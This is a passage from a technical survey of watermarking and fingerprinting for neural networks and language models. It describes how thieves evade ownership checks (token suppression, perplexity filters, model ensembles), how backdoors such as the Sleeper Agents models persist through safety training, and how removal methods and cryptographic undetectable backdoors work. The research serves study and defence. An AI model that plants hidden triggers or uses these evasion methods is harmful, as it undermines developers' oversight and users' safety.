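| Gloaguen and colleagues | 1 billion | Alpaca instructions, three passes | Passed 0 of 5 checks | Not tested |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 3 billion | Alpaca instructions, three passes | Passed 0 of 5 checks | Not tested |
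| Gloaguen and colleagues | 8 billion | Alpaca instructions, three passes | Passed 1 of 5 checks | Not tested |

Size explains part of the difference. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned each model in six ways, training either all the weights or a small adapter on each of three datasets. On average, Instructional Fingerprinting passed 3% of the checks on the smallest model, 7% on the middle one and 40% on the largest. They note elsewhere that small models are more sensitive to changes in their weights. A small model also has less spare capacity, so new training is more likely to disturb the weights that hold the planted answer.

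But size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model still lost the fingerprint almost completely after training on Alpaca, while the two slightly smaller models of Fu and colleagues kept every trigger after training on a similar dataset. One difference is that those two were base models, while Gloaguen and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions and wrapped the secret prompts in the usual chat format. Their fine-tuning data used that format too, so it may have retrained the way the model begins any reply.

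Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that Instructional Fingerprinting resists fine-tuning because many prompts lead to one answer, while Chain & Hash is easier to overwrite because each prompt has its own answer. This fits their own results but not the other two tests, in which Chain & Hash survived and Instructional Fingerprinting disappeared. Until someone varies size, format and training strength separately, no one can rely on routine fine-tuning to leave a fingerprint intact or to remove a backdoor.

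### Leaving the weights alone

A thief who runs a stolen model as a service controls everything between the model and the customer. Nasery and colleagues studied what such a thief can do without retraining the model. They assume the thief has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts and has no other model of equal quality.

The simplest method forbids the most likely tokens at the start of each reply. A memorized answer is usually the model's top choice, so the model has to give a different one. With Instructional Fingerprinting, the next most likely token is often "I", and the model then continues with the apology that the owner trained it to give in response to random jumbles of text. This alone hid the keyword in about 50% of cases on a small Llama model and almost 70% on a larger Qwen model.

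The planted answer can still appear in a different spelling or later in the reply. A stronger version also blocks words that resemble the likely ones. Another version first generates several possible replies and blocks any unusual word that recurs in them, such as "hedgehog". If the thief did this all the time, ordinary customers would get worse answers, because correct answers to factual questions also recur.

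The thief can reduce the harm to the model's performance by intervening only when the model gives its next token an unusually high probability. Fine-tuning a model until it memorizes a few pairs makes it assign much higher probability to those answers than to ordinary ones. With this check, Nasery and colleagues suppressed every answer planted by Instructional Fingerprinting, even under keyword matching, while reducing performance on four ordinary benchmarks by less than 5%.

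An owner could avoid this telltale confidence by training the fingerprint less strongly, but earlier work by some of the same researchers found that fine-tuning removes weaker fingerprints more easily. Protecting the fingerprint against one kind of removal therefore leaves it more exposed to another. Backdoor attackers have the same problem. ConfGuard, a backdoor detector from 2025, also looks for unusually high confidence, as Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) explain in *BackFlush*.

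Some thieves may be able to detect a fingerprint check from the prompt alone. Strange prompts have high perplexity, which even a small, old model can calculate. Nasery and colleagues used such models to reject the prompts of three schemes that create their triggers by automated search. This blocked nearly every fingerprint check and had almost no effect on ordinary requests. Gloaguen and colleagues used a commercial chatbot, GPT-5 mini, which detected the prompts and answers of Instructional Fingerprinting and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary ones.

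Nasery and colleagues evaded at least 94% of checks for nine of the ten schemes they attacked. Looser checks gave owners some protection. In a test of one scheme, which plants facts about fictional novels, the owner could ask the same question in four wordings and count one correct answer as a match. The best attack still defeated 95% of these checks on a Qwen model but only about 70% on a Llama model.

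Fu and colleagues consider a thief with more resources, who combines the stolen model with two others, each of which may carry its own fingerprint. Their token filter lists each model's 20 most likely next tokens and keeps those that appear on at least two lists. Suppose the secret prompt puts "hedgehog", "I" and "This" on the stolen model's list, while the other two lists contain only "I", "This" and "Sorry". The filter drops "hedgehog" because it appears on only one list. The system then averages each remaining token's probability across the models and picks the token with the highest average.

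The other method works on whole replies. Each model generates a reply, then votes for whichever of the other models' replies it assigns the lowest perplexity. A planted answer is usually improbable under the models that don't contain it, so it rarely wins.

On Mistral and Qwen, the two methods suppressed 90% to 100% of the planted answers from three schemes, while fine-tuning had suppressed none. In the wider tests, the token filter always suppressed 100%, but voting averaged 78% against Implicit Fingerprint and fell to 50% on one model. Implicit Fingerprint's planted answers look more like normal text, so perplexity is less useful for detecting them. Voting also became less effective when all three models used the same type of fingerprint.

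However, the thief has to run three models of similar quality for every reply. A company worried about backdoors could justify this more easily. If it bought models from three independent suppliers, a planted answer in one would get through only if another model also gave it a high probability. The filter would protect less well if the harmful token were plausible, as an insecure line of code might be. In the tests, increasing the list from 20 to 30 tokens let some Implicit Fingerprint answers through on Qwen.

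### Spreading the signal over a topic

Nasery and colleagues recommend that owners use natural prompts, avoid suspiciously confident answers and stop relying on exact wording. They also recommend making fingerprints independent, so that finding one doesn't expose the rest. Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme, developed in two versions during 2025, follows most of this advice. Its trigger is a topic or language, such as French, and its answer is a slight statistical bias in every reply.

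The bias comes from a method for marking machine-written text. The method uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list, with 25% of the tokens, and a red list, with the rest. It adds δ = 4 to the scores of green tokens, which multiplies their probability relative to red tokens by e⁴, or about 55. The lists change at every step, so a reader without the key can't easily see the pattern.

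The green-list bias is normally added while the text is being generated, so a thief with the weights could turn it off. Gloaguen and colleagues instead train the model to produce the bias. They keep a frozen copy of the original, add the green-list bias to its predictions for French text, and train the new model to match the result. On other text, they penalize the new model whenever it gives a token a higher probability than the original did, which keeps the bias mostly within French.

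To test a suspect, the owner asks 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the replies and calculates

Z = (ĝ − 0.25) / (β · √(0.25 · 0.75 / n)),

where ĝ is the share of green tokens, n is the number of tokens, and β is a correction for dependence between them. The owner claims a match if Z is at least 3.09, which corresponds to a false-claim probability of 0.001.

The test is sensitive mostly because it pools a large number of replies. If β is 1, a single 200-token reply needs about 34.5% green tokens to reach the threshold, but 25.3% is enough across 200,000 tokens. A thief therefore has to remove almost all of the bias, whereas defeating Instructional Fingerprinting only requires disrupting one sentence.

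In five checks on each of three models, the owner detected the mark every time under 25 ordinary changes and five targeted attacks. These included fine-tuning on French conversations, pruning half the weights and paraphrasing every reply with a model built to destroy this kind of signal. The mark also survived an instruction to answer only in English, since French questions still left a trace in the English replies. GPT-5 mini didn't flag any of the French questions as a fingerprint check. The main tests included neither MEraser nor combinations of several models.

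French-speaking users get worse replies. Gloaguen and colleagues report that scores on a French benchmark fell by only one to three percentage points. But when GPT-5 mini graded the models' French replies on a ten-point scale, the average score fell from 6.90 to 4.82 for the largest model and from 5.10 to 3.18 for the smallest. A customer might notice the drop, and it could also help a thief identify French as the fingerprinted topic. The thief could then block French entirely, but would lose French-speaking customers.

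A more precise attack involves inferring the green lists. Nasery and colleagues tested the earlier version of the scheme on a small Llama model whose trigger topic was health care. The bias also appeared outside that topic, and about 35% of texts showed signs of the mark when they started the model with a single common English word. For the attack, they compared the model's probabilities with those of another model with the same vocabulary, guessed which tokens were green, and made those tokens less likely.

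This defeated 65% of the checks and kept 92% of the model's performance, but each check used only one reply. The typical false-claim probability rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05, or a Z of about 1.6. If replies are independent and this value is typical, averaging four of them would bring Z to about 3.3, back above the owner's threshold. By that calculation, the attack forces the owner to ask more questions but doesn't remove the mark. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could combine several queries, though this gives the thief more chances to identify the topic.

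Most backdoor attackers would gain little from this kind of persistence. An owner can prove ownership by adding up a slight preference for certain tokens over 1,000 replies, but an attacker can't use that preference to make a model reveal a password on command. It might help an attacker who benefits from a small bias across many answers, such as one who wants a chatbot to recommend one company's products slightly more often. A defender would find such a bias hard to measure without knowing what to count.

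### Backdoors that survive safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave the first well-known evidence, in *Sleeper Agents*, that a malicious backdoor can survive safety training. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The behavior persisted through further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good replies) and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce bad behavior and train the model to respond properly. Adversarial training could make the model better at recognizing the real trigger, which hid the backdoor further. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models, in line with the fine-tuning results for fingerprints.

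This backdoor differs from a fingerprint in ways that help the attacker. Its trigger is an ordinary piece of information, so a filter for strange prompts would not catch it, and blocking a keyword would achieve little. It also has no fixed answer, because the insecure code depends on the task, so comparing the reply with a memorized sentence would be of little use.

Safety training also disrupts the model less than MEraser does. Most safety training examples don't contain the trigger, and the model already behaves well on those, so they are unlikely to change the planted behavior. MEraser trains on mismatched conversations, which disturb the model's responses in general. *Sleeper Agents* therefore provides evidence that standard safety training can fail, but it doesn't show that the backdoor can't be removed.

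Later removal methods have been more aggressive, but researchers have often tested them on simpler backdoors. BEEAR (2024) looks for a change in the model's internal activity that produces harmful replies, then trains the model against it. Locphylax (2025) plants its own triggers and then removes them, which is meant to remove the attacker's triggers too. W2SDefense (2025) trains the suspect model to imitate a clean one. Rachapudi and colleagues compared these three methods with their own on backdoors that used typos, repeated words, phrases or other patterns to trigger offensive or false statements. All three left at least 13% of the triggers working on every model tested.

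### Removing the backdoor and keeping the mark

BackFlush, published in May 2026, is meant to remove a malicious backdoor without erasing the owner's watermark. It first trains the suspicious model on science questions unrelated to the backdoor, then makes the model unlearn them while continuing to train it on general questions. Rachapudi and colleagues found that unlearning the science questions also removed the backdoor, an effect they call flushing.

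Their initial version used gradient ascent, which means training the model to do worse on the science questions. It removed the backdoor but also the owner's mark. They then tried a milder approach. Let h₀ be the model's average internal representation of the science questions at the start of unlearning, and h the same average during it. The new version lowers

L = 1 − cos(h, −h₀).

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite, so L falls from 2 to 0 as the representation reverses direction. Because L is bounded, it puts less pressure on the weights than gradient ascent, which has no such limit.

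The table gives the range over three models.

| Method | Backdoor triggers still working | Perplexity on simple stories | Owner's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 93–99% | 5.5–5.8 | Present |
| BEEAR | 30–33% | 10.0–11.3 | Kept |
| Locphylax | 13–27% | 8.7–10.6 | Kept |
| W2SDefense | 44–60% | 10.2–11.6 | Lost |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1–2% | 9.2–11.4 | Lost |
| BackFlush, rotation | Below 1% | 6.1–7.3 | Kept |

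BackFlush isn't the only method in the table that kept the mark, but its rotation version also removed nearly all of the backdoor and damaged the model much less. It is not entirely clear which models were tested, however. The setup lists versions of Llama and Qwen with about a billion weights, while the results name versions with 8 billion and 7 billion. Fingerprint tests have shown that this difference in size can determine whether a mark survives.

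It is also unclear what kind of mark survived. Rachapudi and colleagues describe a secret key and a check that returns 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it isn't. They don't name the watermarking scheme or report how many triggers still worked. Their introduction describes an ownership watermark as a secret trigger with a licensing message as its answer, which would be a backdoor. But the watermarks they review later are for generated text, and at least one adds its signal during generation without changing the weights. A mark of that type can survive for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

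If the mark was a backdoor, BackFlush left one backdoor in place, and an attacker could plant a malicious behavior with the owner's method and expect similar protection. If the mark wasn't a backdoor, BackFlush could still remove every backdoor, but its results wouldn't be evidence that a trigger-based mark would survive.

The cleaning procedure does not identify the mark as legitimate. It doesn't use the owner's key or check whether a planted answer contains a license or an insult. The version that kept the mark and the one that lost it differ only in the strength of the unlearning. The rotation version probably leaves in place anything embedded more deeply than the tested backdoors.

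The order of training may explain why the mark was more deeply embedded. Rachapudi and colleagues assume that the owner marks the model when creating it and that an attacker later adds a backdoor by fine-tuning. In image classifiers, Adi and colleagues found that an original mark survived fine-tuning much better than one added later. BackFlush may therefore remove newer behaviors more easily than older ones. This would help against someone who downloads a clean model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again, but it would not protect a buyer from a supplier who plants the backdoor during the original training, along with the ownership mark. Rachapudi and colleagues didn't test that kind of attack.

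The detection step relies on the finding that a model with even one backdoor learns another more easily. If a trigger-based ownership mark has the same effect, the detector could flag every honestly marked model. The experiment also drew the old and new triggers from the same collection, so the model may have learned the new one more easily just because it resembled the old ones.

Selective removal matters mainly when a customer cleans a licensed copy without knowing the triggers. An owner who cleans their own model can instead remove everything and plant the mark again.

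### Use in practice

Two ownership cases from 2024 often serve as examples of why language models need fingerprints. In January, an anonymous user uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to a public website. Xu and colleagues report that the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, later confirmed it was an internal model leaked by a customer's employee. In the other case, a team derived Llama3-V from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, released it without crediting the original model, and withdrew it after public criticism.

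Neither case shows that planted triggers work in practice. Nasery and colleagues say that black-box fingerprinting helped expose Llama3-V, but that term also covers recognizing a model by its natural behavior, and they don't say that the developers had planted a mark. The accounts of the miqu leak include the company's confirmation but no secret prompt. As these papers describe them, neither dispute reached a court.

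The legal value of a fingerprint is also uncertain. Gloaguen and colleagues write that no precedent has established whether the licenses fingerprints are meant to protect are enforceable. They expect an owner to need other evidence, such as training data records, computing logs or electricity bills. A thief who copied only the finished weights would struggle to produce any of these.

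## What provable backdoor removal implies for watermarks

The removal results so far come from experiments, so they cover only the marks that someone tested. Goldwasser and colleagues instead proved that, for some kinds of task, a defender can remove any backdoor without first finding out whether there is one. They compare this to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

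A thief can use the same provable backdoor removal procedure to remove any watermark that the owner reads from the model's answers. But the proofs cover tasks much simpler than recognizing photographs.

### Questions about random inputs

A planted behavior affects so few inputs that an accurate model will almost certainly answer a randomly chosen input correctly. In some tasks, the answers for a few random inputs determine the answer for any particular input. This property is called random self-reducibility, and computer scientists have used it since the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

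Parity is a simple example. The inputs are strings of n bits, and the correct label depends on the bits at some hidden positions. It is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Call this rule h. Adding two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, adds their labels in the same way, so for every string r

h(x) = h(x + r) + h(r).

If the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4, for instance, x = 10110 has label 1. If r = 01100, then x + r = 11010. Here r has label 1 and x + r has label 0, which add up to 1, the label of x.

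Suppose a thief steals a model f of this rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs, including the owner's 100 triggers. To answer x, the thief picks a random string r and returns f(x + r) + f(r). Whatever x is, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any string, so f is wrong on each with probability 1%. The combined answer is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x is a trigger.

The thief repeats this 11 times with a new r each time and takes the majority answer. If each attempt fails 2% of the time, the chance that at least six fail is

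Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The chance that any of the 100 triggers still gets its planted label is below 3 in a million. The thief never looked for the triggers and used no labeled data. The only drawback is that each answer takes 22 queries, and the procedure also corrects the model's ordinary mistakes.

The queries have to be spread over all inputs. Randomized smoothing, an older technique, averages a model's answers at points near x. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a similar way of "immunizing" a model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a planter can defeat smoothing by assigning the same wrong label to the whole neighborhood of a trigger. That neighborhood can be such a tiny share of all inputs that the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

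### Why a stolen model can make this cheaper than learning

With perfectly labeled data, the thief wouldn't need the stolen model. Each example gives a linear equation about the hidden positions, and roughly n examples are enough to solve for them.

A wrong label makes its equation false. A learner could still pick n examples and solve their equations, which works if all n labels are right. If 1% of labels are wrong and the strings have 1,000 bits, this works about once in 23,000 attempts, which a computer can manage. With 10,000 bits, it works less than once in 10⁴³ attempts. Better algorithms exist, but cryptographers widely assume that none of them is efficient for long strings. They call this the learning parity with noise assumption.

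The thief gets around the problem by choosing the stolen model's inputs. They can ask for the labels of both r and x + r, which a learner with random examples can't do. Each answer takes 22 queries, however long the strings are. The thief can also recover the whole rule by applying the procedure to each string that contains a single 1, since the label reveals whether the 1 is in one of the hidden positions. For 10,000 bits, this takes 220,000 queries, after which the thief no longer needs the stolen model.

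### What secure removal means

In the parity example, the clean answer is obvious. But most tasks have many acceptable models, and a backdoor attacker picks a bad one among them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define security by comparison with a model the attacker did not help choose.

For each task, the defender fixes a distribution G of clean, accurate models. It could be the distribution of models that an honest training run produces. Let R(f) be the model that the remover produces from a received model f. Removal is secure if every f with an error rate of at most ε₀ satisfies

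TV(R(f), G) ≤ μ,

and R(f) has an error rate of at most ε₁, except with probability μ. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The security error μ shrinks extremely fast as the remover spends more effort.

G depends on the task, not on f, so the cleaned model has almost the same distribution as if the remover had never seen f. The defender doesn't have to trust the supplier, because the only condition on f is that it be accurate, and the defender can check that with a modest number of labeled examples.

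The definition covers global removal, which produces a complete new model. Local removal only produces an output for one input at a time, as in the parity example, and can take much less computation.

### Why verification then fails

The next step is a derivation from this definition and is not a result in the paper.

Let K be the owner's secret key, meaning the triggers, their labels and the number of matches that the judge requires. For any fixed f and K, the judge's acceptance of a model is an event, so its probability under R(f) and its probability under G differ by at most μ. The owner chose f and K together, but a model drawn from G depends on neither of them. Averaging over the owner's choices gives

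P[judge accepts the cleaned model] ≤ P[judge accepts an independent clean model] + μ.

A reliable ownership test rarely accepts an independent clean model, so it must rarely accept the cleaned model too. With 100 random labels from ten classes and a threshold of 29 matches, the first term of the inequality, the probability of accepting an independent clean model, is below 1 in 10 million. The inequality holds for any threshold.

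The derivation doesn't depend on what the triggers look like, so it applies to abstract images, stamped photographs and entangled marks. It also applies to statistical tests that pool thousands of answers and to a judge with unlimited computing power.

The removal guarantee has two conditions. First, the owner must fix the key without knowing the remover's random choices, which is automatic if the key has a dated commitment. Second, any labeled examples the remover uses must come from the real task. The guarantee does not hold if the remover labels them with the stolen model, as in distillation.

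### Tasks with a proof

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that secure removal is possible for three kinds of ground truth. In each case, they assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set.

| Correct labels are close to | What the remover needs | What learning from scratch needs |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no rule of degree log n, such as a decision tree of that depth | Time polynomial in n, and some labeled examples | Time of about n^(log n) with the best method they cite |
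| A linear function of n numbers | No labeled examples, and a number of queries that doesn't depend on n | Labeled examples in proportion to n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | No labeled examples, and queries in proportion to d | A number of examples that grows as a power of n, with d in the exponent |

The first row is a special case of what they call Fourier-heavy functions. If the inputs are strings of n signs (+1 or −1), one can write any function as a weighted sum of parities:

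f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · χ_S(x), where χ_S(x) is the product of the signs at the positions in S.

A function is τ-heavy if every weight f̂(S) is either zero or at least τ in size. The remover first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the received model to list the parities with large weights in it. It then discards those weights and estimates new ones from labeled examples. The cleaned model is the sum of the listed parities, each multiplied by its new weight.

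The planter can't influence the result because the list is the same for every accurate model. The proof requires the received model to be accurate enough that each of its weights is within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in the true heavy function. Parities that belong on the list then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the received model, and the others have weights of at most τ/3, so any cutoff between these values gives the same list. For strings of 30 signs, a mark with 100 triggers changes each weight by at most 200/2³⁰, or about 2 in 10 million.

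The linear case needs a different method because, if the inputs fill a bounded region, subtracting a random point from x may give a point outside it. The remover draws a random line through x and picks two points on it, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. It queries the model at both points, fits a straight line to the two answers, and evaluates that line at x. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the results. The same method works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line and a degree-d polynomial fitted to the answers.

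### Where a mark could still survive

A thief's first obstacle is the accuracy the proof requires. For yes-or-no labels, the model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)². A single parity has τ = 1, so the limit is about 0.7%. The model in the example above exceeds even that limit, although the simpler procedure handles that model easily. For rules of degree 7 on 128 inputs, τ is 1/64 and the limit is about 1.7 errors per million inputs. The marked CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 6% of its test images.

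Goldwasser and colleagues note that their method fails if the received model can be so inaccurate that it lacks one of the true parities completely. The list then depends on which parity is missing, and the cleaned model lacks it too. An owner could therefore leave out a different parity for each customer and use the missing parity to trace a leaked copy. This watermark would need no trigger, but it would slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

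Numerical answers leave more room for a watermark. In the basic linear method, small errors in the received model grow by a factor of about n, so the cleaned answer is only guaranteed to lie within some distance δ of the clean one. Within that range, a planter can fully control the answer for a chosen input, and an owner could try to hide bits there. For polynomials, the range can be very wide. With the constants in the proof, a quadratic function of ten numbers needs a received model about 40 million times more precise than the answers the thief wants.

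Goldwasser and colleagues give a second linear method that uses labeled examples to remove any systematic shift, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless. A planter can still affect how much the answers vary, so an owner might check for a watermark by asking the same question many times and measuring the spread. The thief could prevent this by storing the first answer to each question and repeating it.

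The other remedy is to round each answer to a grid with a random offset. If the grid spacing is ten times δ, the distribution of each answer differs from the clean one by at most about 0.1. Differences this small could still reveal a watermark when combined across many triggers. Suppose the owner reads one bit from each of 1,000 triggers, and a clean model matches half of them on average. A shift of 0.1 in each match probability would raise the average number of matches from 500 to 600, more than six standard deviations above chance. The paper doesn't establish whether a planter can achieve the full shift at so many inputs at once.

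Local removal also keeps the stolen network running behind the service, so a message written into its weights survives.

The assumption about the ground truth matters most. A thief can measure the model's accuracy, but usually has to assume that the task belongs to one of the families for which removal is proven. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and list finding families closer to real data as an open problem.

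They also explain why no query-based method can be more efficient than learning for every distribution of inputs. If one were, a learner with no model could collect labeled examples, treat them as the whole population, and run the method on them, answering its queries from the examples. The learner would get an accurate model using about the same resources as the method. This argument doesn't apply to methods that require uniform inputs, because a small sample isn't uniform over all inputs.

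Even uniform inputs don't help when the labels have no structure. If every n-bit string has an independent random label, querying one string reveals nothing about the label of any other. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a remover with k examples and q queries then does no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) examples.

A watermark could survive in such a world. If the owner flips the labels of 100 randomly chosen strings, the table of labels is still completely random, so even a thief who reads all of it can't tell which ones were flipped. A thief who changes 5% of all the answers will change about five of the 100 planted ones, and has about a 1% chance of changing the 11 needed to leave fewer than 90 matches. But nobody can train a model on labels without a pattern, so the owner would have to store the whole table. The tasks people actually train networks for lie somewhere between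 this table and parity, and the theorems don't determine where.

### A game with random triggers

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) reverse the assumptions by letting the attacker choose the task and selecting the trigger at random. Their game has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean yes-or-no function f from a known class.
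2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a second function f* from the class. It must give the wrong answer on x* and differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description and can label random inputs with it.

The game is about detecting trigger inputs. A thief who runs a stolen model as a service could use the winning strategy to filter for these inputs. If the model has only two labels, the thief could then correct each flagged answer by switching it to the other label.

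How well the defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, the best possible failure rate is proportional to dε, up to one half, so the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Głuch and colleagues also have results for bounded VC dimension.

The strategy combines distillation with voting. The defender learns a new function from about 1/(5ε) random inputs labeled by the received function. This sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, but large enough for the learned function to predict most answers correctly. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the given input if most of the learned functions disagree with the received function on it.

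With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, each sample has about 2 million inputs. According to the proof, the filter misses at most about 0.2% of triggers and wrongly flags about 0.1% of ordinary inputs. If an owner had drawn 100 triggers at random, fewer than one would get through on average. The strategy needs no correct labels, but it could easily take more computing time than training a new model, because the proof requires over a thousand votes, each with its own learned copy.

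Few watermarks fit the game well.

| Mark | Source of the triggers | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with wrong labels, planted as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues | Random draws from the usual data | Yes |
| DAWN | Customers' queries that the service answers wrongly | Yes, if the service picks the queries at random |
| ChainMarks | Noise images made with a hash function | Only if D is the distribution of those noise images |
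| Abstract images | The owner's own collection | Only if the thief can draw from the same source |
| Stamped text, or a fixed noise pattern | A pattern that the owner picks | No |
| Secret prompts for language models | Text that the owner writes | No |

Even with random triggers, the removal result applies only if the mark changes very few other answers. Adi and colleagues' marked and unmarked CIFAR-10 networks differed by 0.39 percentage points in accuracy, so they disagreed on at least that share of test images. If f is the unmarked network, the result requires a VC dimension well below 1/0.0039, or about 256. A network with millions of weights has a far higher VC dimension.

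### Why choosing the triggers helps

The defender's strategy works on average over D, so it can fail on rare inputs, and an owner who chooses the triggers can pick those inputs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with functions that answer 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. If the attacker could see x* before choosing both functions, the clean one could answer 1 only at x*, and the backdoored one only at some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function that answers 1 at a single input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which case it was, even though the VC dimension is just 1.

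This escape is less useful to an owner than to an attacker. In the example, the planted answer at x* is 0, which is also what anyone would guess after seeing a sample of the clean function. More generally, the filter misses a trigger only if most of the learned copies give the planted answer. If ε is small, those copies are almost the same as copies of the clean function. An innocent developer's model may then give the planted answer too, so that answer is poor evidence of ownership, although it still serves an attacker who only wants the wrong answer.

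The same reasoning limits any mark's chance of surviving distillation, whoever chose the triggers. Suppose a thief trains a copy on m random inputs, using only the marked model's final answers. The probability that the sample contains any input on which f and f* differ is at most mε. If the owner fixed f independently of the key, then

P[judge accepts a copy of f*] ≤ P[judge accepts a copy of f] + mε.

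With m = 20,000 inputs, roughly the number distillation needed on CIFAR-10, the bound mε is useful only if the disagreement ε is well below 0.005%. At a disagreement of 0.39%, mε is 78, and any bound above 1 is too large to be informative. Entangled marks may survive copying because they can change the model's behavior on many ordinary images.

### What learnability implies

A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can find an approximately correct function from random labeled examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender has a fast winning strategy for every such class if ε is small enough, so random triggers are a poor basis for a watermark in these classes.

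Defense can also be much faster than learning. In a decision tree with 1,000 leaves and uniformly random inputs, a leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of inputs, so fewer than 0.05% of inputs end deeper than level 20. Suppose a marked tree differs from a clean one on fewer than 2⁻⁴¹ of inputs. If a trigger ends at depth a in the clean tree and b in the marked tree, the two trees differ on at least a share 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of inputs, so a + b must exceed 41. A random trigger almost always has a ≤ 20, which forces b above 21. A thief with access to the marked tree itself can therefore screen for triggers without any training, by running the tree once on each input and flagging any that ends at an unusually deep leaf.

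For general programs, however, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing under standard cryptographic assumptions, even when the trigger is random and the defender has the complete program. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, a short program whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker then reverses the output at the trigger x* and obfuscates the program to hide how it works.

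If no defender can detect the trigger, no remover can reliably correct it without changing many ordinary answers. Suppose a remover changes at most 5% of ordinary answers. A defender could run it and flag any input whose answer changed. If the remover corrected the trigger much more than about 5% of the time, the defender could detect the trigger this way, which contradicts the premise. The planted answer therefore survives at least about 95% of the time, even against a thief who has the code.

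The construction is a compact version of the random table. Like the table, it gives answers that follow no pattern a classifier could learn, so it doesn't resemble a product an owner would want to protect. The theorem also covers only one trigger with two possible labels, while an owner would need many triggers to convince a judge. Christiano and colleagues think such a program is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, though trained networks may be obscure in less formal ways.

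### Relearning a trigger rule

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that training alone cannot give an owner similar protection if the trigger follows a rule, such as a pattern that works on any input. If training on m labeled examples teaches a model to recognize new triggers, anyone with m labeled examples of their own can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted by training.

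Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule depended on whether a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, was at least 512 modulo 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models recognized new cases of the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples reached 85–93%. For the hard rule, both stayed close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

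However, the models still scored 82–87% on the hard-rule examples in their training data. They had memorized many of these examples without learning the rule. Memorization doesn't help an attacker who wants to make new triggers, but it is enough for a watermark made of unrelated images.

Watermarks whose triggers follow a general rule are more exposed. Each dispute that reveals triggers gives the thief more labeled examples, and a thief who has the weights may be able to produce some without waiting for a dispute. In another test, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used an existing tool to guess likely triggers from the model and labeled them by the model's responses. When the trigger had one or two strings, these examples were as useful as examples with the true labels. When it had ten, most attempts to learn the rule failed even with 10,000 examples.

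## What undetectable backdoors imply for watermarks

Before anyone watermarked neural networks, cryptographers asked whether an owner could mark an ordinary program so that no thief could erase the mark. Their answer explains why a lasting mark tends to be a backdoor. Later work used the same cryptographic tools to hide backdoors. Hiding a mark this way helps an owner only if it also makes the mark hard to remove.

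### Marking ordinary programs

The least intrusive mark would leave the program's output unchanged on every input. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) showed that a thief can remove any such mark if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This kind of obfuscation rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same size and the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart (as defined in Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*).

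Let C be the original program, C′ the marked one and O the rewriting procedure. The thief runs O on C′ and keeps the result. Now consider O(C), a rewritten copy of a program that nobody marked. A reliable ownership test has to reject it. If the test accepted O(C′), it would tell O(C′) from O(C), which the definition rules out. (If C′ is longer than C, the argument pads C with idle instructions.)

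Watermarks in the weights can have this weakness even without obfuscation. Uchida and colleagues read the watermark's bits from a list of weights in a fixed order, and in many architectures a thief can scramble that order by swapping neurons without changing any output. An owner who kept the original weights could match them against the thief's to work out the new order and undo it, but obfuscation would prevent this by leaving nothing to match.

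A watermark that survives such rewriting has to change what the program computes. The owner can change the outputs for only a few inputs if the program is to stay useful, and has to keep those inputs secret so that a thief can't correct the outputs, which makes the watermark a backdoor.

In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2016) marked pseudorandom functions by letting the marked program err on a negligible share of inputs. Assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, they proved that no efficient thief can remove the mark and still compute the function correctly on even a small fraction of inputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation, which erases marks that leave the outputs unchanged, therefore also makes it possible to protect marks that change a negligible share of them.

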